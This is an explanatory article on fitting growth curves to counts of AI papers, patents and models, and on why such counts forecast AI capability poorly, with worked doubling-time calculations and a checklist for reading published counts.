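# Growth curves of AI research output and their limits as forecasts of AI capability

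## Counting research output and forecasting from the count

The countable products of AI research, or artefacts, include papers, patents, released models, benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), code packages and, in mathematics, theorems added to libraries that a computer can check. The totals have grown so fast that many people fit curves to them and extend the curves into the future. Some also use the counts to forecast what AI systems will be able to do, reasoning that if AI papers, models or benchmarks are multiplying at a given rate, AI will reach a given level of capability by a given year.

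*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) covers five large AI conferences and describes the growth in the papers they accept as exponential. One of them, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), accepted 198 papers in 2017 and roughly nineteen times as many in 2025. The number grew about 44% a year, doubling in a little under two years. If that rate continued, ICLR would accept about 24,000 papers in 2030. To forecast AI capability from that number, a forecaster needs three claims, any of which could be false even if the other two were true: the count follows a curve, the curve will continue, and the count tracks capability.

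### Where the inference can fail

*PRISMA-LLM* (2026), a study of AI-assisted literature reviews, dated 888 papers by month and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the monthly counts from January 2020 to June 2025. The slope of that line gives the monthly growth rate. But the same procedure would produce a growth rate even if a straight line fit the data poorly, for example because growth changed gradually over time or differed between the two halves of the period.

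Growth rates do change over time. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) tracked the share of papers that use AI in several scientific disciplines. On a logarithmic scale, the share rises in a nearly straight line within each era of AI, so an exponential fits each era well. But the line gets steeper from the machine-learning era to the deep-learning era, and again with generative AI, so a single exponential would fit the whole period poorly.

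That series also shows that a curve can fit past data well and still give a bad forecast. Extending the line from the machine-learning era would have given too low a forecast, and extending today's line far enough will give one that is too high, because a share cannot exceed 100%. The 2026 extrapolation in *PRISMA-LLM* is less risky. It sums twelve fitted monthly values, which assumes that the old growth rate holds for another year and a half. Research can slow down however well the curve fits, since funding or the supply of new researchers may run out, or people may find something more interesting to work on.

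Even if the paper count follows the curve and continues to do so, extending it forecasts only the number of papers. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) chart doubling times for research and development, investment and technical performance together under the title "The exponential growth of AI model capabilities", but only the performance figures measure capabilities. For their projection to 2030, they rightly drop the other two groups and extend a series on the difficulty of the tasks that models complete, which doubles about every seven months. They caution that this trend may not carry over to real-world tasks.

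Cam Pedersen's half-joking essay *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026) shows how easily a count of papers can yield a date for the singularity, even though the count measures what researchers find exciting. Pedersen fitted a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date, to five series, including scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test for language models, and the number of papers on the preprint server arXiv about "emergent" behaviour in AI. Only the paper count favoured a finite date, a Tuesday in 2034. Straight lines fitted the other series better, and Pedersen concluded that the hyperbolic growth was in human attention. The essay is weak evidence that capability grows in a straight line, because MMLU scores were already close to their ceiling and one of the five series had only two data points.

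Luke Muehlhauser set a similar test in a 2013 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. He wrote that forecasting human-level AI by extrapolation would require a measure that progresses predictably and for which a given level robustly implies that such AI has arrived, and he knew of none. Counts of papers may well progress predictably, but it is hard to infer from a given number of papers that human-level AI has arrived.

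People often cite chess as a successful forecast. Chess programs had improved steadily for two decades by 1989, and according to the MIRI post, people who extended that trend predicted almost exactly when a program would beat the world champion, which happened in 1997. They were extending a trend in playing strength itself, so they didn't have to infer how well programs played from the number of papers about chess.

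### Stocks, flows and capability measures

A count of artefacts can measure either a stock, the total accumulated so far, or a flow, the number researchers add in one period. For example, all the papers ICLR has ever accepted are a stock, and those it accepted in 2025 are a flow. Often only a chart's small print specifies which one it shows. The difference matters because a stock grows as long as anyone adds anything, so a cumulative chart can keep rising for years after the yearly flow has begun to fall.

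*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) models research output as a flow, such as papers per year, produced by a stock of computers and a stock of people. It finds that AI papers and patents double about every ten years over the long run. *The Pace of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* (2020) reports much faster growth, with AI preprints on arXiv increasing roughly tenfold every six years, or doubling in about 1.8 years. Both measure yearly flows of AI papers, but the first series covers five decades, while the second starts in the 1990s, when arXiv was new. Submissions to arXiv rise both when researchers write more and when more of them adopt the site. A doubling time for AI research is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which papers were counted, where they came from, and when the count began.

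A capability measure quantifies what AI systems can do, rather than how much research people have produced. Examples include a chess rating and a time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. A forecast based on such a measure doesn't have to infer ability from research output, but it still relies on the other two claims. For instance, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) disputes the exponential reading of capability data.

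The number of benchmarks in existence is a count of artefacts, while a model's score on a benchmark measures capability. Douglas and Verstyuk built an index that rises both when a model improves on an existing benchmark and when researchers introduce a new one. It doubles every two and a half to three years, much faster than their counts of papers and patents. Better models and new benchmarks both contribute to that growth, but readers cannot work out how much each contributes from the doubling time alone.

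### Three growth curves and their doubling times

A growth curve is a formula for how a stock or flow changes with calendar time. Most of the curves forecasters fit to research output take one of three forms. In each, N(t) is the count at time t.

Exponential growth adds a constant percentage per period:

N(t) = N₀ · e^(rt)

Here N₀ is the starting count and r is the growth rate. The doubling time, ln 2 / r, is the same at every date. Ravichandra Rao's teaching text for librarians, *Different Models to Explain the Phenomena of Growth and Obsolescence of Literature*, gives the usual shortcut of dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate. At 7% a year the shortcut gives ten years, which is close. At 30% it gives 2.3 years, but the true figure is 2.6, so the logarithm is better for fast-growing AI counts.

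Power-law growth raises the time since a start date to a fixed exponent:

N(t) = a · t^b

With b above 1 the curve bends upwards, with b equal to 1 it is a straight line, and with b below 1 it flattens without ever reaching a ceiling. To find the doubling time T at age t, set a(t + T)^b equal to 2at^b and solve, which gives

T = t(2^(1/b) − 1)

The doubling time lengthens in proportion to the field's age. With b = 2, it is 4.1 years when the field is 10 years old and 8.3 years when it is 20. This lengthening is not a sign of decline, because the number added each year is still rising. The formula also requires a start date, which is not obvious for AI. The 1950s and the deep-learning revival of the 2010s are both defensible choices, and they give very different ages.

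Logistic growth starts out like an exponential and flattens towards a ceiling M:

N(t) = M / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

The date t₀ is the inflection point, at which growth per period stops rising and begins to fall, and the count then stands at half the ceiling. Far below the ceiling the doubling time is close to ln 2 / r. If x is the fraction of the ceiling already reached, the doubling time is

T = (1/r) · ln(2(1 − x) / (1 − 2x))

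When the count reaches a tenth of its ceiling, its doubling time is 17% longer than it was at the start, a difference that would be easy to miss in noisy data. At a quarter of the ceiling, the doubling time is 58% longer. From the halfway point on, the count never doubles again.

The practical problem is that an exponential, a power law and a logistic curve can all have the same current value and growth rate. For example, a count of 100 growing at a continuous rate of 20% a year fits an exponential, a power law of exponent 2 that began 10 years ago, and a logistic curve a quarter of the way to a ceiling of 400.

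| Curve | Doubling time today | Count in 10 years | Count in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 3.5 years, and constant | 739 | 5,460 |
| Power law, b = 2 | 4.1 years, and lengthening | 400 | 900 |
| Logistic, ceiling 400 | 4.1 years, and lengthening until no doubling is left | 331 | 394 |

After twenty years, the exponential forecast is about fourteen times the logistic one. Even today's doubling time does not help distinguish the power law from the logistic curve.

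The shape of the curve also depends on whether a forecaster plots the stock (the running total) or the flow (the yearly output). If the flow grows exponentially, the stock soon grows at the same rate, so it hardly matters which one is plotted. If the stock grows as t², the flow grows only linearly, so at year 10 the stock takes another 4.1 years to double and the flow takes another ten. If the stock is logistic, the flow peaks at the stock's inflection point and then declines. Two analysts can therefore plot different curves for the same field without either making a mistake.

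### Two meanings of "scaling law"

Writers use the term "scaling law" for two different kinds of formula. In machine learning it usually means a neural scaling law, a formula for how a model's error falls with compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training), data or size. Douglas and Verstyuk give a typical form, which they draw from work by Hoffmann and colleagues:

E = E_min + B/D^β + G/P^γ

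E is the error, D is the amount of training data, P is the number of adjustable parameters in the model, and E_min is the lowest error possible on the task. The remaining letters are constants that researchers estimate by training many models of different sizes. If developers divide their compute sensibly between data and parameters, the excess error (the error above E_min) falls as a power of compute. Douglas and Verstyuk put the exponent between about 0.05 and 0.15 for a wide range of models. With an exponent of 0.1, doubling the compute removes roughly 7% of the excess error, and halving the excess error takes about a thousand times as much compute.

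That formula doesn't include time, so forecasting from it also requires a schedule for compute. Douglas and Verstyuk quote an estimate by Sevilla and colleagues that the compute behind milestone models doubled every six months between 2010 and 2022. At that pace, a thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, or five years. The pace depends on budgets and hardware, and if their growth slows, the predicted gains will arrive later even though the scaling law still holds. A neural scaling law also describes one kind of model on one kind of task, whereas growth in a whole field includes the invention of new kinds.

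Rovai (2026), in *Saturating Scaling Laws for Equational Discovery*, uses "scaling law" for the growth of a count. Rovai's programs propose algebraic and logical identities, test them, and keep those that pass. Over short runs, the total kept grows roughly as a power law, t^b, with b between 0 and 1.15 depending on the domain and the program's settings. Here t counts rounds of search, so a faster computer gets through more of them in a year. Rovai opens with neural scaling laws as the inspiration but warns against reading too much into the analogy. Both kinds of law can appear as straight lines on log-log plots, which is probably why they are confused. In forecasting from counts, a formula is a growth curve only if its horizontal axis is calendar time.

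### Who makes these forecasts, and the order of the work

The people who want such forecasts are mostly planners. Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, name decision makers in governments and large organisations, and researchers in AI safety and governance setting their own priorities. They asked a panel of experts to rate forecasting methods from 1 to 5. Extrapolation averaged 4.07 for importance, and the family of methods that includes bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, averaged 3.67, though only six people scored each. Other users have narrower aims. *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (2022) used more than 100,000 papers to forecast which concepts researchers would study together next, as a step towards software that suggests research ideas. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses the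 number of human researchers as a stand-in for research effort, to examine whether AI progress would speed up once AI systems do the research. A wrong count can do more harm in planning than in suggesting research topics, because a poor date for advanced AI could misdirect a safety budget for years, while a poor topic wastes someone's afternoon.

A forecaster using a count must first decide what to count and build a series that means the same thing from year to year. The next step is to identify mechanisms that might produce each growth curve and tests that can distinguish the curves on data they were not fitted to. Libraries of formal mathematics are convenient for trying this because they record the date of every addition. Earlier forecasts from counts, going back to Derek de Solla Price's work on the growth of science, show how well such extrapolations have held up. Linking output to capability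 requires separate evidence. Some comes from benchmarks and from economic models that relate research output to people and computers, but the most direct check is whether more output has accompanied more capability. Even if a count passes these tests, a forecaster could instead extrapolate a measure of capability directly.

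## Choosing what to count and building the series

Several organisations publish counts of AI research, and their newest figures range from a 3% fall in notable AI models to a 57% rise in models uploaded to a public repository. Much of the difference comes from what each organisation counts as one unit and where it looks for units. Benchmarks and the theorems in Mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics, raise similar problems and are covered separately below.

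### Papers

arXiv publishes the most current count of papers. Authors filed 136,823 papers under computer science in 2025, according to *Article statistics for 2025*, up from 59,288 in *Article statistics for 2020*. That is growth of 18% a year, or a doubling every 4.1 years.

Computer science is broader than AI, and no single arXiv category covers all of AI. According to arXiv's *Computer Science* page, the cs.AI category excludes several areas, including machine learning and computer vision, which have their own categories. Anyone counting AI papers on arXiv has to choose a set of categories. *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* used four (cs.AI, machine learning, neural computing, and the machine-learning category in statistics) and found that the monthly number of papers doubled about every 23 months. The AI Index (2021), a yearly report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered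 AI (HAI), counted 5,478 AI-related papers on arXiv in 2015 and 34,736 in 2020, a doubling every 22.5 months.

The two results agree closely, but growth at that pace could not have lasted. Two more years of it would have produced about 72,700 AI-related papers in 2022, more than the 70,084 papers that authors filed under all of computer science that year.

Cross-listing also complicates the count, because an author can file a paper under one main category and list it in others. Cross-listing added 12,154 papers to computer science in 2020 and 15,395 in 2025, and including them lowers the growth rate from 18% to 16% a year. The effect is far larger in arXiv's statistics archive, which shares many machine-learning papers with computer science. The archive's own papers rose from 4,878 in 2017 to 5,450 in 2019, or about 6% a year. With cross-lists included, the total rose by 50% a year over the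 same period and then fell by 39% by 2022, although the archive's own papers were still increasing. That rise and fall came mostly from how people labelled papers.

Even the count for a past year can change. An April 2024 copy of arXiv's *Computer Science* statistics lists 46,514 papers for 2019, while the current version lists 47,408. arXiv now also requires review articles and position papers in computer science to pass peer review elsewhere first, so counts from before and after that change don't cover quite the same kinds of paper.

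Monthly counts also vary by season. Computer science papers fell 17% from October to November 2025 and 16% between the same months of 2020, so the 2025 drop doesn't by itself indicate a slowdown. Comparing a month with the same month a year earlier avoids the seasonal effect, provided the month is complete. *Authors and titles for January 2026* had 10,471 entries before January was over, already more than the 9,602 papers and cross-lists of January 2025.

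The AI publication series in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) grows much more slowly. It rises from about 102,000 publications in 2013 to 258,000 in 2024, an average of 8.8% a year, or a doubling time of 8.2 years. Growth in 2024 was only 6.3%. The series counts English-language computer science publications in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, that an automatic classifier labels as AI from details such as title and abstract. Journals account for 63% of these publications and conferences for 24%, so the series covers a different part of the literature from arXiv's.

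The AI Index has used OpenAlex only since 2025. Its 2021 edition reported that AI journal publications grew 19.6% in 2019 and 34.5% in 2020, far above the average rate in the newer series. Joining the two series would create a structural break, a date at which the process behind the data changes.

### Conference papers and submissions

The three best-known machine-learning conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR. NeurIPS accepted about 5,300 papers in 2025, according to Paper Digest's *NeurIPS 2025 Papers & Highlights* (2025). The number of papers accepted at ICLR grew about 44% a year from 2017 to 2025, much faster than the number of computer science papers on arXiv did after 2020.

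Organisers decide how many papers to accept, so acceptances partly measure conference policy. Submissions follow researchers' activity more closely, but they count some papers more than once because authors often send a rejected paper to the next conference. Suppose the three conferences reject 75% of submissions and authors resubmit half of the rejected papers to another one. Each submission then leads to 0.375 further submissions on average, so each distinct paper generates an average of 1/(1 − 0.375) = 1.6 submissions in total. If authors instead resubmit 80% of rejected papers, the average rises to 2.5, and submissions grow by more than half with no increase in the number of distinct papers.

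Submissions and acceptances can also grow at different rates. The AI Index reported that at the Black in AI workshops, which run alongside NeurIPS, submissions in 2019 were 2.6 times their 2017 level and acceptances were 2.1 times theirs. The doubling times are 1.5 and 1.9 years. Two years of data from one workshop are weak evidence about the whole field, but the gap shows why a chart labelled "conference papers" needs to specify whether it plots submissions or acceptances.

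### Four definitions of an AI patent

Patent offices record every patent they grant, so coverage is less of a problem than for papers, but deciding which patents concern AI is difficult. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2022) applies four definitions to US patents granted from 1990 to 2019.

| Definition | What makes a patent an AI patent | Patents | Average yearly growth | Recent trend |
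|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword | Its text contains a term from a list covering learning algorithms, symbolic systems and robotics | 67,187 | 16% | Accelerating |
| Science citation | It cites at least one paper from the scientific field of AI | 178,004 | 15% | Slowing |
| World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) | It matches a set of technology codes, keywords, or combinations of them | 158,652 | 14% | Accelerating |
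| US patent office | A machine-learning classifier assigns it to one of eight areas of AI, including hardware and planning | 595,047 | 13% | Slowing |

Of the 735,565 patents that meet at least one of the four definitions, only 10,859, or about 1.5%, meet all four (Hötte and colleagues print 1.36%, which doesn't match their totals).

The growth rates differ because each definition covers a different mix of older and newer technology. Researchers chose the keywords to reflect recent developments, so they favour fast-growing areas such as deep learning. The patent office's classifier covers much more, including established areas of computing where the number of patents is large and has grown steadily, so the recent surge has less effect on its overall growth rate. The citation method can only find patents that cite scientific work, and only about a third of US patents granted in 2019 did so.

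A count growing at 16% a year doubles in 4.7 years, and one growing at 13% doubles in 5.7. That gap is modest, and Hötte and colleagues found that only the patent office's set grew significantly more slowly than the others. The recent trends matter more to a forecaster, who in 2019 would have concluded that AI invention was growing rapidly if they used keywords, but levelling off if they used science citations.

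The averages in the table can also overstate growth, because they are simple means of yearly growth rates. A count that rises by 50% one year and falls by a third the next ends where it started, but its average growth rate is 8%. Calculating growth from the first and last counts avoids this error but makes the result depend heavily on those two years.

All four sets show weaker growth in the early 2000s, but patenting in many other fields declined then too, so the slowdown may not be specific to AI. Dividing AI patents by all patents helps to separate changes in AI from changes in patenting overall. By that measure, AI rose from 1–2% of US patents in the 1990s to between 3% and 17% in 2019, depending on the definition.

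### Notable models, large models and uploaded models

The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a database of notable models. Its curators include a model if, for example, it advanced the state of the art, has historical significance or is highly cited. Stanford HAI used a snapshot of the database from 12 February 2026 to count 33 notable models in 2014, 119 in 2023, 98 in 2024 and 95 in 2025. The count grew by an average of 10% a year from 2014 to 2025, but it fell after 2023.

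The recent fall may not be real, because Epoch keeps adding older models and a new model has had little time to collect citations. Stanford HAI's own publications show how large the revisions could be. Its 2026 report lists 50 American and 30 Chinese notable models for 2025, while the web version of the same chapter, *Research and Development*, lists 59 and 35. Adding those 14 models to the 2025 total would turn a 3% fall into an 11% rise, unless the 2024 total also went up.

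Counting only models whose training compute exceeds a fixed threshold, say 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, seems more objective, and one published forecast of frontier models used this method. But many leading developers no longer disclose the information needed to check whether a model qualifies. Epoch then estimates compute from the hardware and how developers used it, or from the model's design and training data. If neither method works, it can infer compute from benchmark performance. Models counted on that basis are included because they perform well, so using the count to predict performance would be partly circular.

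As training runs get larger, more models cross a fixed compute threshold each year, even if developers release the same number of models. The count then reflects growth in compute, and it will flatten once nearly all the models that qualify for the database are above the threshold.

Hugging Face, a public platform where anyone can upload a model, is at the other extreme. Stanford HAI's quarterly figures add up to roughly 321,000 model uploads in 2023, 751,000 in 2024 and 1.18 million in 2025. Uploads grew 134% in 2024 and 57% in 2025. Each upload counted is a repository, which may hold a new system or a slightly altered copy of someone else's. In data cleaned by Stanford HAI's collaborators, the 200 most-downloaded models each week account for about half of all downloads.

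Filtering out obscure items lowers the count but may not change the growth rate. GitHub, the main platform for sharing code, had about 5.6 million AI projects in 2025, but only 206,880 had at least ten stars, the platform's equivalent of a bookmark. The two series follow similar paths, so the filter matters much more for estimating how much serious AI software exists than for measuring how fast the total is growing.

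| Series | One unit | Newest level | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv computer science | A paper with its main category there | 136,823 in 2025 | 18% a year, 2020–2025 |
| AI publications in OpenAlex | A computer science publication that a classifier labels as AI | About 258,000 in 2024 | 8.8% a year, 2013–2024 |
| Conference papers | An accepted paper | About 5,300 at NeurIPS in 2025 | 44% a year at ICLR, 2017–2025 |
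| US AI patents | A granted patent that meets one of four definitions | 67,187 to 595,047 in total, 1990–2019 | 13–16% a year |
| Notable models | A model that Epoch's curators select | 95 in 2025 | 10% a year, 2014–2025 |
| Hugging Face models | An uploaded repository | About 1.18 million in 2025 | 57% in 2025 |

### One archive, several doubling times

Forecasters can get quite different doubling times from the same source. arXiv's computer science archive is a good example because its records go back to the 1990s. One analyst using the archive as a rough stand-in for AI might count only papers whose main category is in it, while another might also include cross-lists. Each can count either the new papers in each period or the cumulative total, and can start the series in 2004 or 2020.

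For a count that goes from N₁ to N₂ in n years, the average doubling time is

T = n · ln 2 / ln(N₂/N₁)

With the flow of main-category papers from 2020 to 2025, this gives 5 × 0.693 / ln(136,823/59,288), or 4.1 years.

The stock requires a total for every year. To keep the arithmetic short, the example uses totals for 1995, 2004, 2013, 2020, 2022 and 2025, and assumes constant percentage growth within each gap. *Article statistics for 1995* lists 254 papers, and *Article statistics for 2004* lists 911. *Article statistics for 2013* lists 6,127 for the first five months, which scales to about 14,700 for the year. Counting from the start of 1995, the stock was about 304,000 main-category papers at the end of 2020 and 772,000 at the end of 2025, a doubling time of 3.7 years.

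| Window | What counts as an AI paper | Doubling time of the flow | Doubling time of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2025 | Main category only | 2.9 years | 2.9 years |
| 2004–2025 | Cross-lists included | 3.0 years | 2.9 years |
| 2020–2025 | Main category only | 4.1 years | 3.7 years |
| 2020–2025 | Cross-lists included | 4.6 years | 3.8 years |

The longest doubling time is more than 1.5 times the shortest. Over ten years from 2025, the longest would multiply the count by about 4.5 and the shortest by about 11, although both come from the same archive. Including every year's total in the sum would change the stock figures slightly, but the gap between the windows is much larger than that change.

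Over the long window, the stock and the flow grow at nearly the same rate, as expected when growth is roughly exponential. Their rates differ more after 2020 because the flow's growth slowed to 18% a year, from roughly 22% since 2013, and the stock's growth rate changes only after a delay.

Growth estimates vary even more over shorter windows. The flow of main-category papers grew 8.7% a year from 2020 to 2022 and 25% a year from 2022 to 2025, giving doubling times of 8.3 and 3.1 years. Someone who started the series in 2022 would see rapid exponential growth, while someone who ended it that year would have concluded that the boom was ending.

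These are all counts of computer science papers on one site. Doubling times vary even more across the stricter definitions of an AI paper above, from 1.9 years for AI-related papers on arXiv in 2015–2020 to 8.2 years for AI publications in OpenAlex in 2013–2024. The periods differ, so the definition can't explain the whole gap.

### Why a cumulative chart looks smooth

Each point on a cumulative chart contains all the earlier ones. If S is the stock and F the flow, then

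S(t) = S(t − 1) + F(t)

and the stock's growth in a year is F(t)/S(t − 1). Once the stock is large, even a big swing in the flow barely changes that ratio.

Epoch's counts of notable models show how a cumulative total can obscure changes in yearly output. The yearly numbers from 2017 to 2020 were 55, 37, 68 and 50, a fall of a third followed by a rise of 84% and another fall. The cumulative totals for those years, counted from 2014, were 166, 203, 271 and 321, which look like steady progress on a chart. From 2023 to 2025, the yearly number fell by 20% while the cumulative total rose by 32%.

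A cumulative chart can look smooth even when the yearly counts vary randomly. Suppose a field releases an average of 50 models a year, with independent random variation that has a standard deviation of 15, or 30% of the mean. After twelve years the expected total is 600. Because the random variations partly cancel, the standard deviation of the total is 15 × √12, or about 52, which is 9% of the expected total. The cumulative chart will therefore be close to a straight line.

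One unusually productive year raises every later point in a cumulative series. The points therefore aren't independent observations, and a close fit to them is weak evidence for any growth curve. A forecaster who publishes a cumulative chart should show the yearly numbers alongside it.

The choice of starting year can also make a stock's growth misleading. Suppose a stock of AI publications is built from the OpenAlex series starting in 2013, with the years between the published figures filled in at a constant rate. It would reach about 1.8 million publications by the end of 2023, and the 258,000 added in 2024 would increase it by 14%, for a doubling time of 5.2 years. The flow grew 6.3% that year, for a doubling time of 11.3 years. Including a million earlier publications would lengthen the stock's doubling time to 7.9 years, so the 5.2-year figure comes partly from starting the count at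 zero in 2013.

### A checklist for published counts

- Find out what one unit is. A "model" could be a notable system that curators chose or one of a million uploads, and a "conference paper" could be a submission or an acceptance.
- Check whether the chart shows a stock or a flow. If it shows a stock, subtract each year's total from the next to recover the flow.
- Look for the rule that makes something "AI", and whether another reasonable rule gives a different trend. For papers on arXiv, check which categories the count includes and how it treats cross-lists.
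- Ask whether the database, classifier or submission rules changed during the period.
- Recalculate the growth rate with a different start and end year.
- Treat the latest period with suspicion, since it may be incomplete or subject to revision. Compare months only with the same month in other years.
- Write down the date of the data, because the same source may have a different total next year.

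## Deriving the candidate growth curves

Every growth curve depends on an assumption about what makes a field grow and what holds it back. An equation for dN/dt, the rate at which researchers add items to the stock N, makes that assumption explicit, and solving it gives the curve. Forecasters who disagree about the curve can then argue about the assumption, which is often easier to check than a slight bend in noisy data.

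### Constant output per existing item

The simplest assumption is that each existing item leads to the same number of new ones every year, however many items there are:

dN/dt = rN

Dividing by N and integrating gives the exponential curve. If items also drop out of use, r is the birth rate minus the death rate.

In *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, Price (1965) estimated r from citations. He found that the average paper receives one new citation a year and that a new paper contains about 12 citations. About one new paper therefore appears each year for every 12 that exist, which is growth of about 8%. Later papers cite a paper at half the original rate once it is ten years old, but by then twice as many papers exist to cite it, so the number of citations it receives each year stays nearly constant.

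If every new paper cites 12 earlier ones in the same literature, the average number of citations each existing paper receives per year must equal 12 times the annual growth rate, whatever that rate is. In a field growing at 4% a year, that would be about half a citation. The citation rate therefore does little to explain the growth rate. Growth is exponential in this model only if citations per paper stay constant over time, so a forecaster who relies on the exponential must assume that they will.

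An earlier paper, *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science* (Price, 1951), instead explains exponential growth by how researchers join a field. If output is proportional to the number of researchers, and new researchers join in proportion to the field's activity, the literature grows exponentially. The total number of papers on determinants and matrices doubled every 11.8 years from 1760 until about 1880, then grew roughly linearly. Price suggested that the research front had moved on and new researchers had stopped joining the field. He also thought the effect might come from how people draw boundaries around fields. Similarly, the number of AI papers on one method may level off while researchers move to another and the total number of AI papers keeps growing.

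### Recombination with diminishing returns

Researchers make many new things by combining old ones, so a larger stock gives them more material. But many combinations are useless, and doubling the stock may less than double the output. A simple equation that allows for this is

dN/dt = K · N^k

K sets the overall pace, and k measures how strongly output depends on the stock. With k = 0.5, doubling the stock raises yearly output by 41%. Separating the variables and integrating gives, for any k other than 1,

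N(t) = [N₀^(1−k) + (1 − k)Kt]^(1/(1−k))

When k is below 1, the starting stock N₀ matters less over time, and the curve approaches a power law with exponent b = 1/(1 − k). With k = 0 it is a straight line, as in Price's mathematical example, and with k = 0.5 the stock grows as the square of time. Setting k = 1 gives the exponential equation again.

The solution also determines the start date, which a forecaster fitting a power law directly would have to choose. If r₀ is the current growth rate, the stock behaves as though it started b/r₀ years ago. With k = 0.5 and growth of 20% a year, the implied start is ten years ago, even if the field's first paper appeared much earlier.

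When k is above 1, the expression in square brackets shrinks to zero and the count becomes infinite after 1/((k − 1)r₀) years. The table adds other values of k to the earlier example of 100 items growing at a continuous rate of 20% a year.

| k | Curve | Doubling time today | Count in 10 years | Count in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Straight line | 5.0 years | 300 | 500 |
| 0.5 | Power law, exponent 2 | 4.1 years | 400 | 900 |
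| 0.9 | Power law, exponent 10 | 3.6 years | 619 | 2,893 |
| 1 | Exponential | 3.5 years | 739 | 5,460 |
| 1.1 | Infinite after 50 years | 3.3 years | 931 | 16,538 |
| 1.5 | Infinite after 10 years | 2.9 years | Infinite | – |

Raising k from 0.9 to 1.1 changes today's doubling time by about three months, but it changes the forecast for year 20 by a factor of almost six. Few series of research output are clean enough to estimate k that precisely.

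Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, write the exponent as 1 + δ and point out that any positive δ makes the curve reach infinity at a finite date. They fitted curves of this kind to world population and economic output, and put the date at 2052, give or take ten years. They interpret the singularity as a sign that a different regime must take over before then, and note that the population's growth rate had already peaked around 1970. Similarly, a curve with an exponent above 1 can describe past growth in research output, but it cannot hold until the date at which it becomes infinite.

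A curve that starts with explosive growth can later become a straight line or a plateau, depending on which limits the model includes. In *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era*, Dolgonosov (2026) assumes that each new piece of knowledge can connect with everything before it, so the rate of production, v, increases at a rate of av². On its own, this assumption also produces a singularity. Multiplying av² by (1 − bv), to represent limited resources, makes v level off at 1/b, and the stock of knowledge then grows in a straight line. A further term for lost and obsolete knowledge lowers that level or, if the losses are large enough, stops production, so the stock plateaus.

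### A fixed pool of things to find

Suppose a field contains M things to find, and that past finds help researchers look for more. Attempts are then proportional to N, but only a fraction 1 − N/M of them lead to something new:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/M)

The solution satisfies N/(M − N) = e^(r(t − t₀)), and rearranging it gives the logistic curve. Growth per period is proportional to N(M − N), which is largest at N = M/2, so the inflection point lies at half the ceiling.

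A fixed pool isn't enough to produce the S shape. If researchers make a constant number of attempts, c, each year and past finds don't help them, the equation becomes dN/dt = c(1 − N/M), with the solution

N(t) = M(1 − e^(−ct/M))

This curve has the same ceiling but slows from the start. *A Coupon-Collector Model of Machine-Aided Discovery* (2017) models discovery in roughly this way, as random draws from a fixed collection, and matches the result to the logistic curve that earlier studies had found in data. The match relies on an approximation that works only when the count is close to its ceiling. The model therefore supports only the last part of the logistic curve, because the early exponential part needs past discoveries to speed up new ones.

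Both versions also assume that every item is equally easy to find. *Quantifying the Ease of Scientific Discovery* (2009) measured how the size of newly discovered objects changed over time, on the assumption that larger ones are easier to find. The average diameter of newly found minor planets fell by about 2.5% a year from 1802 to 2008, and an exponential decline fitted well. The size of newly found mammals fell at nearly the same rate, but the fit was much looser. If researchers find the easy items first, growth slows earlier than on a logistic curve and the last items take much longer to find.

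There is no obvious fixed pool of possible AI papers, since two people can write papers about the same result. The supply of researchers or money is more likely to limit the number of papers. The equation can stay the same, with M now the largest stock of papers those resources can support, but M changes whenever a government or company changes its budget.

By Price's (1965) rule, levelling off takes about three doubling periods of the earlier free growth, whatever the ceiling. On a logistic curve, going from a quarter to three quarters of the ceiling takes 2 ln 3/r, or 3.2 early doubling times, which is close to Price's figure. Going from a tenth to nine tenths takes 6.3. For a count that once doubled every two years, levelling off would therefore take about six or thirteen years, depending on which range is used.

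### Successive waves

A field that reaches a ceiling may find a way past it. As *Big and Small* (2010) recounts, Price thought that research at its ceiling could die out, but also that a reorganisation or a new technology could start another period of exponential growth. Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, apply this idea to AI, which has had several booms separated by slumps, and model the running total of well-known AI systems as a sum of logistic curves:

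N(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

Wave i adds up to aᵢ items, grows fastest at date mᵢ, and has an early growth rate of 1/wᵢ.

The sum is flexible, so it is easy to fit and hard to refute. Three waves need ten parameters, counting the starting level a₀. If a new wave arrives every five years with twice the ceiling of the last, the total approximately doubles every five years and resembles an exponential with small ripples. If all the waves are the same size, the total rises in steps around a straight line. The formula has a ceiling only because the forecaster stops adding waves, and the equation doesn't predict when the next one will begin. Jin and colleagues therefore make their forecast of a decline in deep learning conditional on there being no fundamental innovation.

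### Heaps' law and the adjacent possible

A different approach starts from the number of attempts rather than the calendar. Heaps' law, which comes from linguistics, relates the number of distinct words D in a text to its total length n:

D(n) ∝ n^β, with β below 1

New words keep appearing, but less and less often. For research output, n could be the number of papers and D the number of distinct ideas in them.

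The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman used the term "adjacent possible" for everything that is one step away from what already exists. He suggested that new things keep appearing because making one of them brings others within reach. Online video sharing, for example, became possible only once connections were faster. The pool of possible finds is not fixed, because each find enlarges it.

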